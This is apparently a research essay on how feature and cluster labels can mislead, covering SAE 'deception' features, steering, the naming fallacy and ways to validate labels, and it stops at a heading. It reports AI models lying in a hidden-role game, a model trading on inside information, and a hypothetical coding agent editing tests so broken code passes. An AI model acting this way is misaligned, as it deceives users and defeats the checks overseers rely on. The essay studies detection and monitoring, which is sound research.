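A label such as "deception" attracts more interest than most, because a feature that was active whenever a model lied would be a valuable alarm. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested some features with such labels in a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to secret teams. The model receives an invented record of earlier rounds and is told that it is the hidden leader of one team. The other players then ask which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. All 38 models lied at least once.

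The researchers used SAEs for a Gemma model to check features whose automatic labels concerned deception. Those labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. Even that feature may not be a good indicator of lying, because the game is about secret roles and the feature could be just as active when a player tells the truth.

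They then adjusted more than 100 features related to deception in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In a version of the game with teams of Snails and Slugs, the model led the Slugs but kept claiming to be a Snail, even with these features at their lowest setting. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. But that is an easier test, because a model can hardly discuss bananas without using certain words, whereas "I am a Snail" is an ordinary sentence that is a lie only because of what happened earlier in the game.

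DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the study is small. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so "at least once" could mean once in 2 trials for one model and once in 30 for another. The main text describes the features as dormant in most examples but gives no rates, and it doesn't give the number of games at each setting. Failing to stop the lies in a few games doesn't rule out an effect that would show up in a few hundred.

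If the result holds up, it could have at least three explanations:

- **The labels are wrong.** The explainer may have seen a few passages about betrayal and missed what they really had in common.
- **The features track talk about deception.** They may be active on news reports about misinformation or novels about traitors, whoever wrote them and however honestly. The label would then be accurate, and the mistake would lie in expecting the feature to catch a liar.
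- **Single features do not hold lying.** The model may lie through many features acting together, most of which also do other things, so that turning some of them down leaves enough of the rest.

DeLeeuw and colleagues raise the first and third possibilities. The second fits the labels well, since "misinformation in news contexts" names a subject that people write about, and a player who says "I am a Snail" isn't discussing misinformation. It also resembles the finding that many features responded to words that usually come with reasoning. But it explains only why the features were inactive, not what the model was using to lie, so the third possibility could also be true. Comparing the features' activity on lies, on truthful answers in the same game, and on honest writing about lies would help separate the first two possibilities.

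DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more encouraging result with insider trading. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared overall patterns of SAE activity without relying on labels. The patterns were clearly different when the model made the trade and when it refused. But the features that differed most included "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns", so the difference could simply reflect the presence of a trade in one group and not the other. The experiment shows that SAE activity was related to what the model did, but doesn't show that it was related to dishonesty.

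### What a feature is active on and what it does

A label can accurately describe when a feature is active without describing its effect. An SAE learns the two separately. Its encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder determines what the feature adds to the model's activations. Most automatic labels are written from examples that activate the feature, so they describe only when it is active. Liu and colleagues found that the encoder and decoder had different meanings for most of the features they classified.

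*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature that was strongly active on the word "primary", so a label about that word would have scored well. *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it. When the researchers steered with this feature at high strength, the model just repeated "school", as though finishing the phrase "primary school". Steering with another feature, which they chose for its effect on the output, produced fluent text on the intended subject.

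"Primary" is a fair label for what the model has read when the first feature is active, but "school" would be better for predicting what the model will write next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) finds that descriptions that combine both kinds of evidence do best on tests of both.

A feature's effect on a model's output can be quite predictable from the model's weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features' meanings without using activating examples. They calculated from the weights which words each feature should make more likely, and picked out the features whose words clearly belonged together, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Then they set one of these features to zero on a passage where it was active and measured how much the model's score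 for the predicted word changed. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar size that had no clear set of words. Removing the feature with the clear set changed the score more in 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer.

Only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models had a clear set of words, though, and that share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples. The rest may have effects that no short list of words describes. Some influence which earlier parts of the text the model uses. A label such as "legal language" could be accurate for one of these features without helping anyone predict what removing the feature would do.

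### Steering by different amounts

The result of steering also depends on its strength. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt steered features of Llama 3.1 8B and had the model complete short sentences. For the tennis feature the sentence began "My favorite sport is", and for the coffee feature "My favorite drink is".

| Label of the feature | Strength | How the model continued |
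|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | 0 | baseball |
| | 1 | soccer |
| | 2 | tennis |
| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | 0 | a margarita |
| | 5 | coffee |
| | 6 | hot tea, and only then coffee |
| | 8 | hot tea, then coffee, with the grammar starting to break down |

No single strength works for every feature. Tennis appeared at a strength of 2, but some other features had no visible effect below 10. The table shows only one answer per setting, from a fixed random seed, so soccer may have appeared before tennis by chance. Sampling many answers at each strength would show whether soccer tends to appear before tennis as the strength increases.

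Steering can also expose a bad label. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it strongly and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's activity and its effect both followed the letters "coff", so only the label was wrong. Two features in other layers have exactly the same label, but they are active on different words and have different effects.

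Another feature, labeled as references to climate change and its impacts, was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Its strongest examples may well have been about climate change, but a monitor that counted any activation as a mention of the subject would flag nearly every token.

Ronge and colleagues also found features that behaved as their labels suggested. One for regret and sadness turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a gloomy one, and another for lists turned an account of photosynthesis into a labeled list. Their main coffee feature was active on German and Japanese text about coffee as well as English. That is better than Karne's results for Serbian might suggest, but it is one feature with an easy subject, tested in two widely used languages besides English. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show that problems exist and are easy to find, so their study can't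 be used to estimate what share of labels fail.

Researchers often steer a feature to confirm its label, but the result can easily depend on the strength they choose. In the tennis example, a researcher would have reported that the label was right after trying only a strength of 2, but wrong after trying only 1. A researcher who raises the strength until tennis appears will nearly always find confirmation.

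## How does the choice of name change the conclusion?

A cluster's name becomes part of the conclusion when someone reports the cluster's size under that name. "Cluster 7 holds 100 transcripts" describes an algorithm's output, but "Agents cheated in 5% of transcripts" is a claim about agents. The accuracy of that claim depends on how well the label fits the transcripts in the cluster.

### One hundred transcripts named "cheating on tests"

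Suppose a company clusters 2,000 transcripts of coding agents, and a language model names one cluster of 100 transcripts "cheating on tests". A reader who sees only the cluster's name and size will conclude that 5% of the transcripts involve cheating. Auditors then read all 2,000 transcripts.

| | Cheating | Not cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cluster | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Elsewhere | 19 | 1,881 | 1,900 |
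| Total | 79 | 1,921 | 2,000 |

The corrected rate counts the transcripts that fit the name, wherever they are:

```
rate = (cluster size × share that fits + the rest × share that fits) / total
     = (100 × 0.60 + 1,900 × 0.01) / 2,000
     = 3.95%
```

The name is wrong for 40% of the cluster, but the rate is only about a quarter too high because the 19 missed cases offset some of the 40 false ones. If there had been 40 missed cases, the 5% rate would have been exactly right even though the name was still wrong for 40% of the cluster, so an accurate rate is not evidence that the name fits.

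Few auditors would read all of the other 1,900 transcripts. If they read a random 190 and found two cases of cheating, they would estimate 20 cases among the 1,900, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 71. The overall rate could be anywhere from 3.1% to 6.6%, even though they had read every transcript in the cluster.

Now suppose the agent edited a test file in all 100 transcripts. In 60, it changed the test so that broken code would pass. In the other 40, the test was out of date or the user had asked for the change. The neutral name "edits a test file" would then be true of every member of the cluster, but it would support far fewer claims.

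| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a test file. | its actions |
| The edit broke the rules of the task. | its actions and the user's instructions |
| The agent wanted to pass without fixing the code. | its reasoning, or what it does when the shortcut is unavailable |
| The agent meant to mislead the user. | all of this, and what it told the user |

The name "cheating on tests" suggests all four claims, while "edits a test file" suggests only the first. The cluster still contains the 60 suspicious transcripts under the neutral name, but anyone who wants to call them cheating has to give reasons. The auditors' 3.95% figure also depends on what they count as cheating. If they had required some sign that the agent knew its code was broken, they would probably have counted fewer than 79 cases.

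Neutral names have a cost, because a safety team skimming a thousand of them could easily pass over "edits a test file".

Some conclusions don't depend on the cluster's name. If 200 of the next month's 2,000 transcripts are closest to the same cluster centre, the cluster has doubled from 100. (If the company reruns the clustering instead, it may be counting a different group.) Concluding that cheating has doubled also requires the share of real cheating in the cluster to have stayed the same. If the extra 100 transcripts are all routine updates to old tests, the cluster contains no more cheating than before.

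A comparison between models can even reverse. Suppose that models A and B each produced 1,000 of the original transcripts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the cluster | 40 | 60 |
| Cheating in the cluster | 35 | 25 |
| Cheating elsewhere | 9 | 10 |
| All cheating | 44 | 35 |

B has more transcripts in the cluster but cheats less, so the cluster's name would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion about which model cheats more.

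### The naming fallacy

Psychologists have a long-running version of this problem. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis explains such correlations with a variable that nobody observes directly:

```
score on test i = loading i × factor + error i
```

The errors are unrelated, so the tests don't correlate among people with the same value of the factor. Latent class analysis and latent profile analysis use unobserved groups of people instead of a factor. In each case the analysis produces a number or a group, which the researcher then gives a name such as "general intelligence". The *naming fallacy* is treating the factor or group as the thing its name refers to.

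In 1983, the psychologist Norman Cliff warned users of new computer programs for latent-variable models that the variables they measured were still distinct from the theoretical ones they stood for. Revelle (2012), in *Psychology 454*, lecture slides adapted from a textbook by Rex Kline, lists "Believing that naming a factor means it is understood" among common errors of interpretation. The list also includes reifying latent variables, or treating part of a model as a thing in the world.

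General intelligence is the classic example of a disputed name. van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla use one term for the statistical model and another for its causal interpretation, in which intelligence produces the test scores. The distinction matters because the same correlations between scores could arise without any single cause, for example if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests.

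Rigdon (2022), in *The proxy of Dorian Gray*, accuses other marketing researchers of once again treating factors as real things. He argues that a factor can't be equated with a concept because the data don't fully determine the factor. If the test scores account for half of a factor's variance, two sets of factor scores can fit the data equally well and yet be uncorrelated. The name "intelligence" would suit both sets equally, although they would rank people quite differently. VanderWeele (2024) also challenges the common assumption that the unobserved variable exists and has effects, but still considers factor analysis powerful.

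A name can also be mistaken for an explanation. *The reification problem: the difference between naming and understanding* (2017), an essay on applied psychology, objects to the statement that a pilot crashed "because he lost situation awareness". The phrase may accurately describe what happened, but it doesn't explain why it happened.

In recent medical studies, the name given to a group of questionnaire scores can suggest more than the scores support. *Latent profiles of post-traumatic growth in patients with recent hysterectomy* divides patients into three groups with average growth scores of 27.92, 52.28 and 74.83, and names the lowest group, with 18% of the patients, the "negative growth group". On the usual form of this questionnaire, zero means no growth, so a score of 28 means a little growth. A reader who saw only the name would conclude that these patients had changed for the worse.

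*Latent profile analysis of depression in older adults spouse caregivers* names one group "Unstable Affective Depression" because its scores vary from one question to the next. Most readers would take "unstable" to mean that the caregivers' moods changed over time.

Researchers sometimes check such names against the scores that suggested them. *Potential profile analysis of return-to-work readiness and self-efficacy* names one group of breast cancer patients "Proactive Maintenance-High Efficacy" because of its high scores on those scales. It then reports these high scores as "confirming the validity of the class labels", but this check could hardly have failed because the name came from the same scores. *Beyond one-size-fits-all evidence* recommends validating profiles on independent data before using them in care, and describes them as useful summaries that should not become fixed labels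 for patients.

### Usage statistics from Clio

Clusters of conversations have the same problem when their names are used in statistics about how people use AI. Tamkin and colleagues report that "Web and mobile application development" accounts for more than 10% of a million conversations with Claude. That claim depends on the label, so it matters how well they checked Clio's labels.

They reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters by hand. The titles were accurate for 99% of the clusters made from ordinary conversations and 96% of those made from conversations that safety tools had flagged. Most of the inaccurate titles in the flagged group were too vague about the type of harm. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, which is far better than the 40% in the invented example and would hardly change a figure like 10%. But the reviewers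 were judging finished titles, which is easier than agreeing on new ones.

This review covers the equivalent of the 40 false cases but not the 19 missed ones. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several clusters may describe the same behaviour, so conversations that fit one cluster's title can easily be in another cluster. This could matter a great deal for small clusters. Suppose a cluster holds 1,000 of the million conversations and 970 of them fit its title. If just one in a thousand of the remaining 999,000 also fits, the true total is 1,969, about twice the cluster's size.

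Their test on synthetic conversations, where the correct categories were known, does count both kinds of error. They report 94% accuracy on ordinary topics and 84% on harmful ones, some of which overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. But the test used 20 broad categories for ordinary topics and 18 for harmful ones, so it gives little information about the thousands of narrower clusters.

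Errors in the summaries could also bias the statistics. The reviewers judged 93% of the summaries of ordinary conversations to be accurate. The failures were mainly in long conversations with several topics, where a summary might omit some requests but usually kept the more harmful ones. These omissions and the instruction to prefer harmful names at the higher levels could together make harmful use look more common than it is.

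Tamkin and colleagues take the most care where a wrong name could hurt someone. Clio found a large cluster of requests, from many accounts, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff used the cluster's name only to decide where to look. They investigated the accounts, found that they were coordinated, and banned them. Anthropic takes no automated action based on clusters alone.

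Tamkin and colleagues apply similar care to a cluster named "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes". Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged only 31% of its conversations. A story with sensitive themes need not break any rule, so the name alone doesn't show that the classifiers missed the other 69%. To identify possible misses, they instead had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was. In a separate check on 200 conversations, such ratings correlated with human ones at 0.84. They also state that Clio can't establish what users intend, so a cluster name like "cheating" can't be read as a finding about motives.

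### Claims of experience and features labeled "deception"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, drew a much more surprising conclusion from feature labels. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment. Meanwhile, they turned up or down SAE features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In the main comparison, they adjusted two to four features at once, with 50 trials in each direction. Llama claimed to be conscious in 96% of the trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up.

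Their argument runs as follows:

1. If the claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying features for deception and roleplay should produce more of them.
2. It produced fewer.
3. Taken at face value, this implies that models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences.

With the neutral names "feature A" to "feature F", the percentages are the same and step 2 still holds, but steps 1 and 3 disappear because nothing then connects the features with honesty.

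The argument also depends on the labels describing how the features change the model's answers, not just the text on which they are active. One label is "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". If the label is taken literally, amplifying this feature should make Llama hide that it is a machine. Instead, amplifying it produced denials of consciousness, and the printed examples from amplified trials include "I am a machine processing language, not experiencing." For most of the labels, Berg and colleagues can explain such denials as the deception itself, but that explanation fits this label badly.

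The features may simply make Llama more likely to bring up pretence and simulation. In another amplified answer, Llama called its own words "a fabrication of awareness". The labels would then be accurate about the subject but would not show which answer was sincere.

Berg and colleagues tested whether the features affect honesty more generally. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features turned down and 20% with them turned up. The difference went the same way in 28 of 29 categories, which is good evidence that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But this compares the two settings with each other, not with Llama's usual answers, so turning the features down may not have made the answers any more truthful than usual. The model that judged the answers could choose only between "truthful"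 and "deceptive", so an honest mistake counted as deception.

Other studies of features with similar labels have mixed results. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes a secrecy feature in the older Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it strongly, Claude planned to lie to the user, which matched the label. However, DeLeeuw and colleagues could not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying in a game by turning down features with deception labels.

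*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) tested ten features related to deception in a small Qwen model, using transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Turning the features down made all the deceptive answers non-deceptive, which supports the idea that suppression makes a model more honest. Turning them up made 21% of the non-deceptive answers deceptive, but it also made 50% of the deceptive answers non-deceptive. So amplifying a "deception" feature doesn't reliably increase deception, although step 1 assumes it does.

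A rival explanation is that companies train their models to deny being conscious, and turning the features down weakens this training. Berg and colleagues reply that the features had no such effect after other prompts, such as one about the history of Rome. Llama never claimed to be conscious after those prompts. They also found little systematic change in content that training discourages, such as violence and self-harm, although the average toxicity rating on a five-point scale was 1.00 with the features turned down and 2.05 with them turned up. These checks address how specific the effect is, but it could be very specific even if all the labels were wrong.

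Berg and colleagues don't claim that the models are conscious, and they can't rule out that the features partly undo training. They add that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, in which case roleplay features would not be involved. They also warn that training models to suppress claims of experience could make them more opaque and harder to monitor. That warning depends on the features being about honesty, so a wrong label would weaken their recommendation about training as well as a theory about what models experience.

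### Rewriting the labels before comparing models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use feature labels to find differences between collections of text, but their conclusions depend much less on those labels. Their toolkit, first released in December 2025, has Llama 3.3 70B read the texts and records which of its SAE features are active on each one. To compare two models' answers, they proceed as follows:

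1. Find the 200 features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers.
2. Have a language model write a new label for each, using passages on which the feature is active and passages on which it is not.
3. Have a language model combine these labels into at most ten hypotheses about how the answers differ.
4. Have a language model read every answer and judge whether it has the property in each hypothesis.
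5. Keep a hypothesis if the judged frequencies differ by more than one percentage point.

The published percentages come from step 4, which doesn't use the features. A bad label may lead to a useless hypothesis or hide a good one, but it can't create a difference unless the judge also finds one in the answers. The main remaining risk is that the judge misunderstands the wording or applies it too generously to one model's style.

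The wording still affects the size of a difference. Jiang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok-4 "clarifies ambiguities" more often than nine other leading models, by 20 percentage points. In their appendix, the closest hypothesis is that an answer asks for more context, with phrases like "let me know", and the gap is 45.6 points. The gap is 19.3 points for admitting a possible misunderstanding and 46.3 for offering further help at the end. All of these support the conclusion that Grok-4 differs from the other models, but "clarifies ambiguities" suggests that it pays attention to what users mean, while "offers further help" could describe a stock closing line.

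Even the name in an answer key can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues tested the toolkit on answers rewritten in known tones. For the tone they named "organized", the instructions were to write the answer as a list of frequently asked questions. The feature that differed most was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content". A judge scored this label as only half right, although it described the texts better than "organized" did.

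A new label for one feature changed the conclusion of a study of OpenAI models. The researchers noticed that a feature labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena" increasingly accompanied requests for roleplay, and they chose this pair from about 70 largely because it looked interesting. Under that label, they might have reported that newer models write more nature poetry. The new label described giving life to objects and settings. The researchers then wrote 185 new roleplay prompts, and a judge found that each generation of models personified objects more, with GPT-5 doing so almost every time. Nobody tested the old label on these answers, so it may also describe them.

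In the training data for Tulu-3, an open language model, researchers found that features for mathematics in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the answers. When they read the passages, they found a fixed phrase, "I hope it is correct". The labels alone could have suggested that the data trained the model to be optimistic about mathematics. When the researchers gave Tulu-3 new problems, it often added the phrase if a problem had several parts and a named character, even in some programming questions. This finding doesn't depend on the feature's name, because anyone can search the answers for the phrase.

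## How can a label be checked before anyone relies on it?

Researchers often publish labels without showing that they checked them. *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) reviewed 20 articles from leading political science journals that mentioned topic models. Nineteen printed lists of the topics' typical words, and more than half gave readers nothing else to judge the topics by. Only five reported testing whether particular topics meant what the researchers said they meant. Some researchers probably checked more than they reported, because careful reading is hard to show in print.

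Seven steps would catch most of the errors labelers make. They are ordered to save work, so that four people aren't asked to name a group that disappears when the algorithm runs again.

| Step | What it rules out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the grouping again | a group that depends on one random start or one setting | computing time |
| 2. Mix in randomly filled groups | names that people would give to any sample of the same data | extra groups to name |
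| 3. Have several people name each group without a suggestion, with "no clear meaning" allowed | one person's reading, or agreement that comes from a shared suggestion | many hours of reading |
| 4. Write down what the label includes and excludes | a label too vague to be wrong | a little thought |
| 5. Test that definition on unseen members and on near misses | a label that fits only the strongest examples, or fits neighbouring groups just as well | dozens of items to read per label |
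| 6. If the label implies a cause or an effect, intervene | a label that is right about when something happens but wrong about why, or about what it does | new experiments |
| 7. Report the results for each label | a good average that hides bad labels | a few lines per label |

### Running the grouping again

Researchers can compare two runs cluster by cluster. For each original cluster, they find the new cluster that overlaps with it most and calculate the Jaccard index:

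```
Jaccard index = items in both clusters / items in either cluster
```

*LLmFPCA-detect* (2025) reports a stability score for each cluster, averaged over 200 random resamples of the data. The averages ranged from 76% to 94%, and the researchers counted 75% or higher as stable, though that cutoff is only a convention. Separate scores are more useful than one for the whole grouping because each label belongs to one cluster.

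Some clustering algorithms leave items out as noise, and which items they leave out can change between runs even if the clusters do not. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) grouped descriptions of AI agents, then repeated the grouping from four other random starts. The researchers compared runs using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. It averaged 0.969 for descriptions that both runs had put in a cluster, but 0.705 with the unclustered descriptions included. The name of one of these clusters would probably still fit after a rerun, but the number of items under it could be quite different.

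Groups made by a language model may vary more. In *AgentGrad* (2026), a language model sorted the same items five times, and the index was 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another. This is better than chance, as the researchers point out, but still low for anyone who wants to name the groups, because a group from one run may have no clear counterpart in the next.

The clustering settings are worth varying as well as the random start. In *From Repetition to Recognition*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) had a language model label clusters of claims from news articles about two main topics, the war in Ukraine and climate change. Only 2% of the labels concerned climate with the usual minimum cluster size of 25, compared with 27% to 34% with smaller minimums. At the usual setting, the algorithm had treated most of the climate groups as noise because they were too small. Checking the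 names afterward could not have revealed this, because hardly any climate clusters were left to name.

Researchers should also choose a grouping before anyone reads the groups, so that nobody picks the version with the most appealing names. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the researchers ran the clustering from 30 starting points for each possible number of clusters, chose between the results without reading any text, and only then described the clusters.

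### Naming without a suggestion

Several people then name the remaining groups, along with a few groups of randomly chosen items from the same data. They aren't shown any suggested names, to avoid anchoring. Upravitelev and colleagues also hid how many texts each label covered, in case raters judged the label's frequency instead of its wording.

Each person naming a cluster should get a separate random sample of its transcripts. If people who read different transcripts still choose similar names, the similarity can't come from reading the same sample.

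The random groups show what result to expect by chance. An alternative is an intruder test, in which people try to pick out the item that doesn't belong. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people found the intruder 93% to 98% of the time for topics of chatbot conversations.

This part of the procedure takes a lot of people's time. In *vONTSS* (2023), online workers took 70 to 80 seconds to rate a list of ten words and 100 to 115 seconds to pick out the word that didn't belong in a list of six. *vONTSS* used at least 18 workers per topic, which was enough to distinguish the two best methods statistically. Whole transcripts take much longer to read than these word lists.

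### Turning the name into a definition

A short name leaves many cases undecided. Ying and colleagues give the example of a topic whose top words include "health", "care", "access" and "affordable". A reader can't tell from these words whether the topic is healthcare or reproductive rights. A finding that female legislators discuss the topic more often would mean something quite different under each label.

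A definition lists what counts and what does not, including the cases most likely to cause disputes. People can then disagree with the definition or find items that don't meet it. The best exclusions come from neighbouring clusters, because they contain the items a vague label would also cover.

Ying and colleagues tested whether more careful labeling produces better labels, using a topic model of US senators' Facebook posts. Team members wrote one set of labels after reading 50 posts per topic, and research assistants wrote another from the topics' typical words alone. The assistants used "Economy" for the topic that team members called "Student Loan/Debt", and "Military Affairs" for "Military Sexual Assault". Online workers then read a post and chose either the best of four labels or the one that didn't belong. They did better with the more careful labels in both tasks. The team had chosen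 20 topics that its members found coherent and labeled consistently, so these topics were easier than average.

The workers also did much better when the wrong answers could come from military topics as well as domestic ones. Drug abuse is easier to distinguish from terrorism than from healthcare. An easy test can fail to reveal that a label is vague, as with the label "the word 'stop'".

Each answer cost $0.08, and a batch of 500 usually cost less than $50 and took an afternoon. Workers must choose a label even if none fits, which is a weakness of the design. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) avoids this by adding "None of the above" to the four topic names.

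### 4.58 out of 5 and 56% correct

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) checked its cluster names by having people rate them. The study clustered posts that the social network Bluesky had marked as harmful or otherwise acted on, and a language model summarised and named each cluster. Three annotators then rated 31 of the names from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate"). They saw the name, the model's summary and up to ten posts. The average rating was 4.58, and none of the 93 ratings was below 3.

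This design makes it easy to approve a name. The annotators saw the name and a summary explaining how the posts fitted together, so they only had to recognise a connection. They didn't have to think of a better name or notice that the same name would suit a neighbouring cluster. The posts also came from a sampling method that favoured the clearest members, and the clustering algorithm had already set aside up to 53% of the posts in a category as noise. The ratings are reasonable evidence that few of the names were badly wrong, but weaker evidence that the names were specific, even though the scale covered specificity.

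The main thing missing is a comparison with wrong names. The 4.58 average would be impressive if annotators had also rated names borrowed from neighbouring clusters and given them an average of 2, but it would mean very little if those names had averaged 4.

In *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked rejected items as well as confirmed ones. Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements, reviewed 5,898 possible errors in the notes and confirmed 618. A physician then judged 21 confirmed errors and 9 rejected ones without knowing which were which. The physician upheld 20 of the 21 confirmed errors (95%), but also judged all 9 rejected ones to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues explain that the models had strict rules and could reject a real error as too minor or as normal practice in medical notes.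 That is plausible, but the 95% still doesn't show that the models had separated real errors from false ones, and checking only confirmed errors would not have revealed this problem.

*Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) recommends giving people a task that reveals quality indirectly, instead of asking them for a rating. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to a language model. They had sorted texts into 64 clusters to find out which subjects were missing from collections of recorded speech. For each cluster, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the texts nearest the centre and some from neighbouring clusters, then wrote a title, a description, and criteria for inclusion and exclusion. To test the labels, a language model assigned texts held back from the labeling, one at a time, to the 64 labeled clusters.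 It chose the right cluster 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing.

The assignment test measures whether a label contains enough information for a judge to match a new text to the cluster the algorithm put it in. If a label is too broad, the judge assigns it texts from other clusters, and if it is too narrow, the judge assigns some of its own texts elsewhere. But a mistake doesn't always mean that the label is bad. If the 64 clusters formed 32 pairs, and both clusters in each pair had nearly the same subject, such as recipes, every label could be true of its cluster and a perfect judge would still get only about half of the texts right. The judge can also misread a text.

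The Bluesky names' rating of 4.58 out of 5 can't be compared directly with the 56% that the speech study's labels scored on the assignment test. A rating has no chance level and depends on how generous the raters are, so 4.58 doesn't mean that the names were 92% correct. The 56% depends on the number of clusters and how much they overlap, and would probably have been far higher with four choices instead of 64. The Bluesky names might have scored less than 56% on the assignment test, and the speech study's labels might well have earned ratings above 4.5. Only using both tests on the same clusters would show how the two scores compare.

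It is practical to have a language model repeat the assignment task for every cluster, but someone should check a sample of its answers by hand. Upravitelev and colleagues found that two language models judging narrative labels agreed more with each other than either did with people.

### What twenty random members can establish

The simplest test of a definition is to draw members of the cluster at random, leaving out any that the labeler has already seen, and count how many fit. Suppose that all 20 fit. This doesn't prove that the whole cluster does. If a share p of the members do not fit, the chance of drawing 20 that all do is (1 − p)^20. The 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

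```
(1 − p)^20 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139
```

Up to about 14% of the cluster may therefore still not fit. More reading lowers the bound, but slowly.

| Random members read, all of which fit | Share that may still not fit (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one of the 20 sampled members doesn't fit the label, the upper bound on the share of misfits in the cluster rises from 14% to about 22%. The true bound is somewhat lower for small clusters, since 20 members are a large part of a cluster of 50.

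In a second check by Fox and colleagues, a clinician with no part in the study reviewed 12 confirmed errors and upheld them all. The paper's 95% interval starts at 75.8%, so even with this perfect result, nearly a quarter of such confirmations could be wrong. Audits often find items that don't fit their labels. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* used a classifier to extend its category labels to unlabeled descriptions. The researchers checked 150 of the classifier's labels at random and found 78.7% correct, with an interval from 71.4% to 84.5%. They then used a stricter threshold for accepting a label.

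The formula assumes that every member had the same chance of selection, so it fails if the examples are the strongest ones. In the invented cluster of apologies, all ten transcripts nearest the centre fitted the label "refuses medical questions". From that result, the formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of the cluster that doesn't fit, but the true share is 70%. If the ten had been drawn at random, the chance that all of them would fit would have been 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. The ten central transcripts all fitted because they resembled one another, and reading a hundred more from the same region might not have helped. The same problem arises with the passages on which a feature is most active.

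The bound also applies to only one label at a time. If each of 64 labels were wrong for 14% of its cluster, about three would get 20 out of 20 by chance.

Auditors should decide what counts as an error before they start, because a small change in that standard can affect the result more than any other factor. Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same 1,295 possible errors under two sets of instructions. It confirmed 9.3% under the strict set and 79.0% under the lenient one.

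### Testing effects and reporting each label

A label that implies a cause or an effect needs an experiment. Before amplifying a feature or setting it to zero, researchers can write down how strongly they will intervene and what should change. They also need a comparison, such as the unrelated feature of similar size that Liu and Deng removed. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) already included tests of the "causal faithfulness of feature descriptions". For a cluster of transcripts, which has no direction to amplify, researchers can change the agent's situation instead. The maintainers of a coding benchmark did this when they removed the stored history that agents had copied from.

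The results should then appear separately for each label. In a separate part of the Bluesky study, which tested the moderation service itself, Singh and colleagues agreed that 83.7% of 1,000 posts marked as harmful were harmful. They agreed with 100% of the porn labels but only 50.9% of the rude labels. Most of the posts marked as rude were replies, which the annotators saw without the rest of the conversation, so missing context may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, someone who relied on the average would have trusted the "rude" label far too much.

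An average can also hide disagreement between raters. Upravitelev and colleagues had two raters, both authors, mark labels that described recognisable disinformation on subjects outside the dataset's usual topics. The raters' combined rate was almost the same for two labelling methods, at 8.7% and 8.6%. But of the labels that at least one rater marked, both raters marked only 9 of 31 for one method and 14 of 53 for the other.

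Researchers can also require each cluster to meet a minimum score. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) keeps a cluster only if a language model assigns at least 60% of its members back to it. The overall figure in the speech study was 56%, just below this minimum. Cuervo and colleagues don't report figures for individual clusters, so readers can't tell which of the 64 labels would pass.

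### One cluster from start to finish

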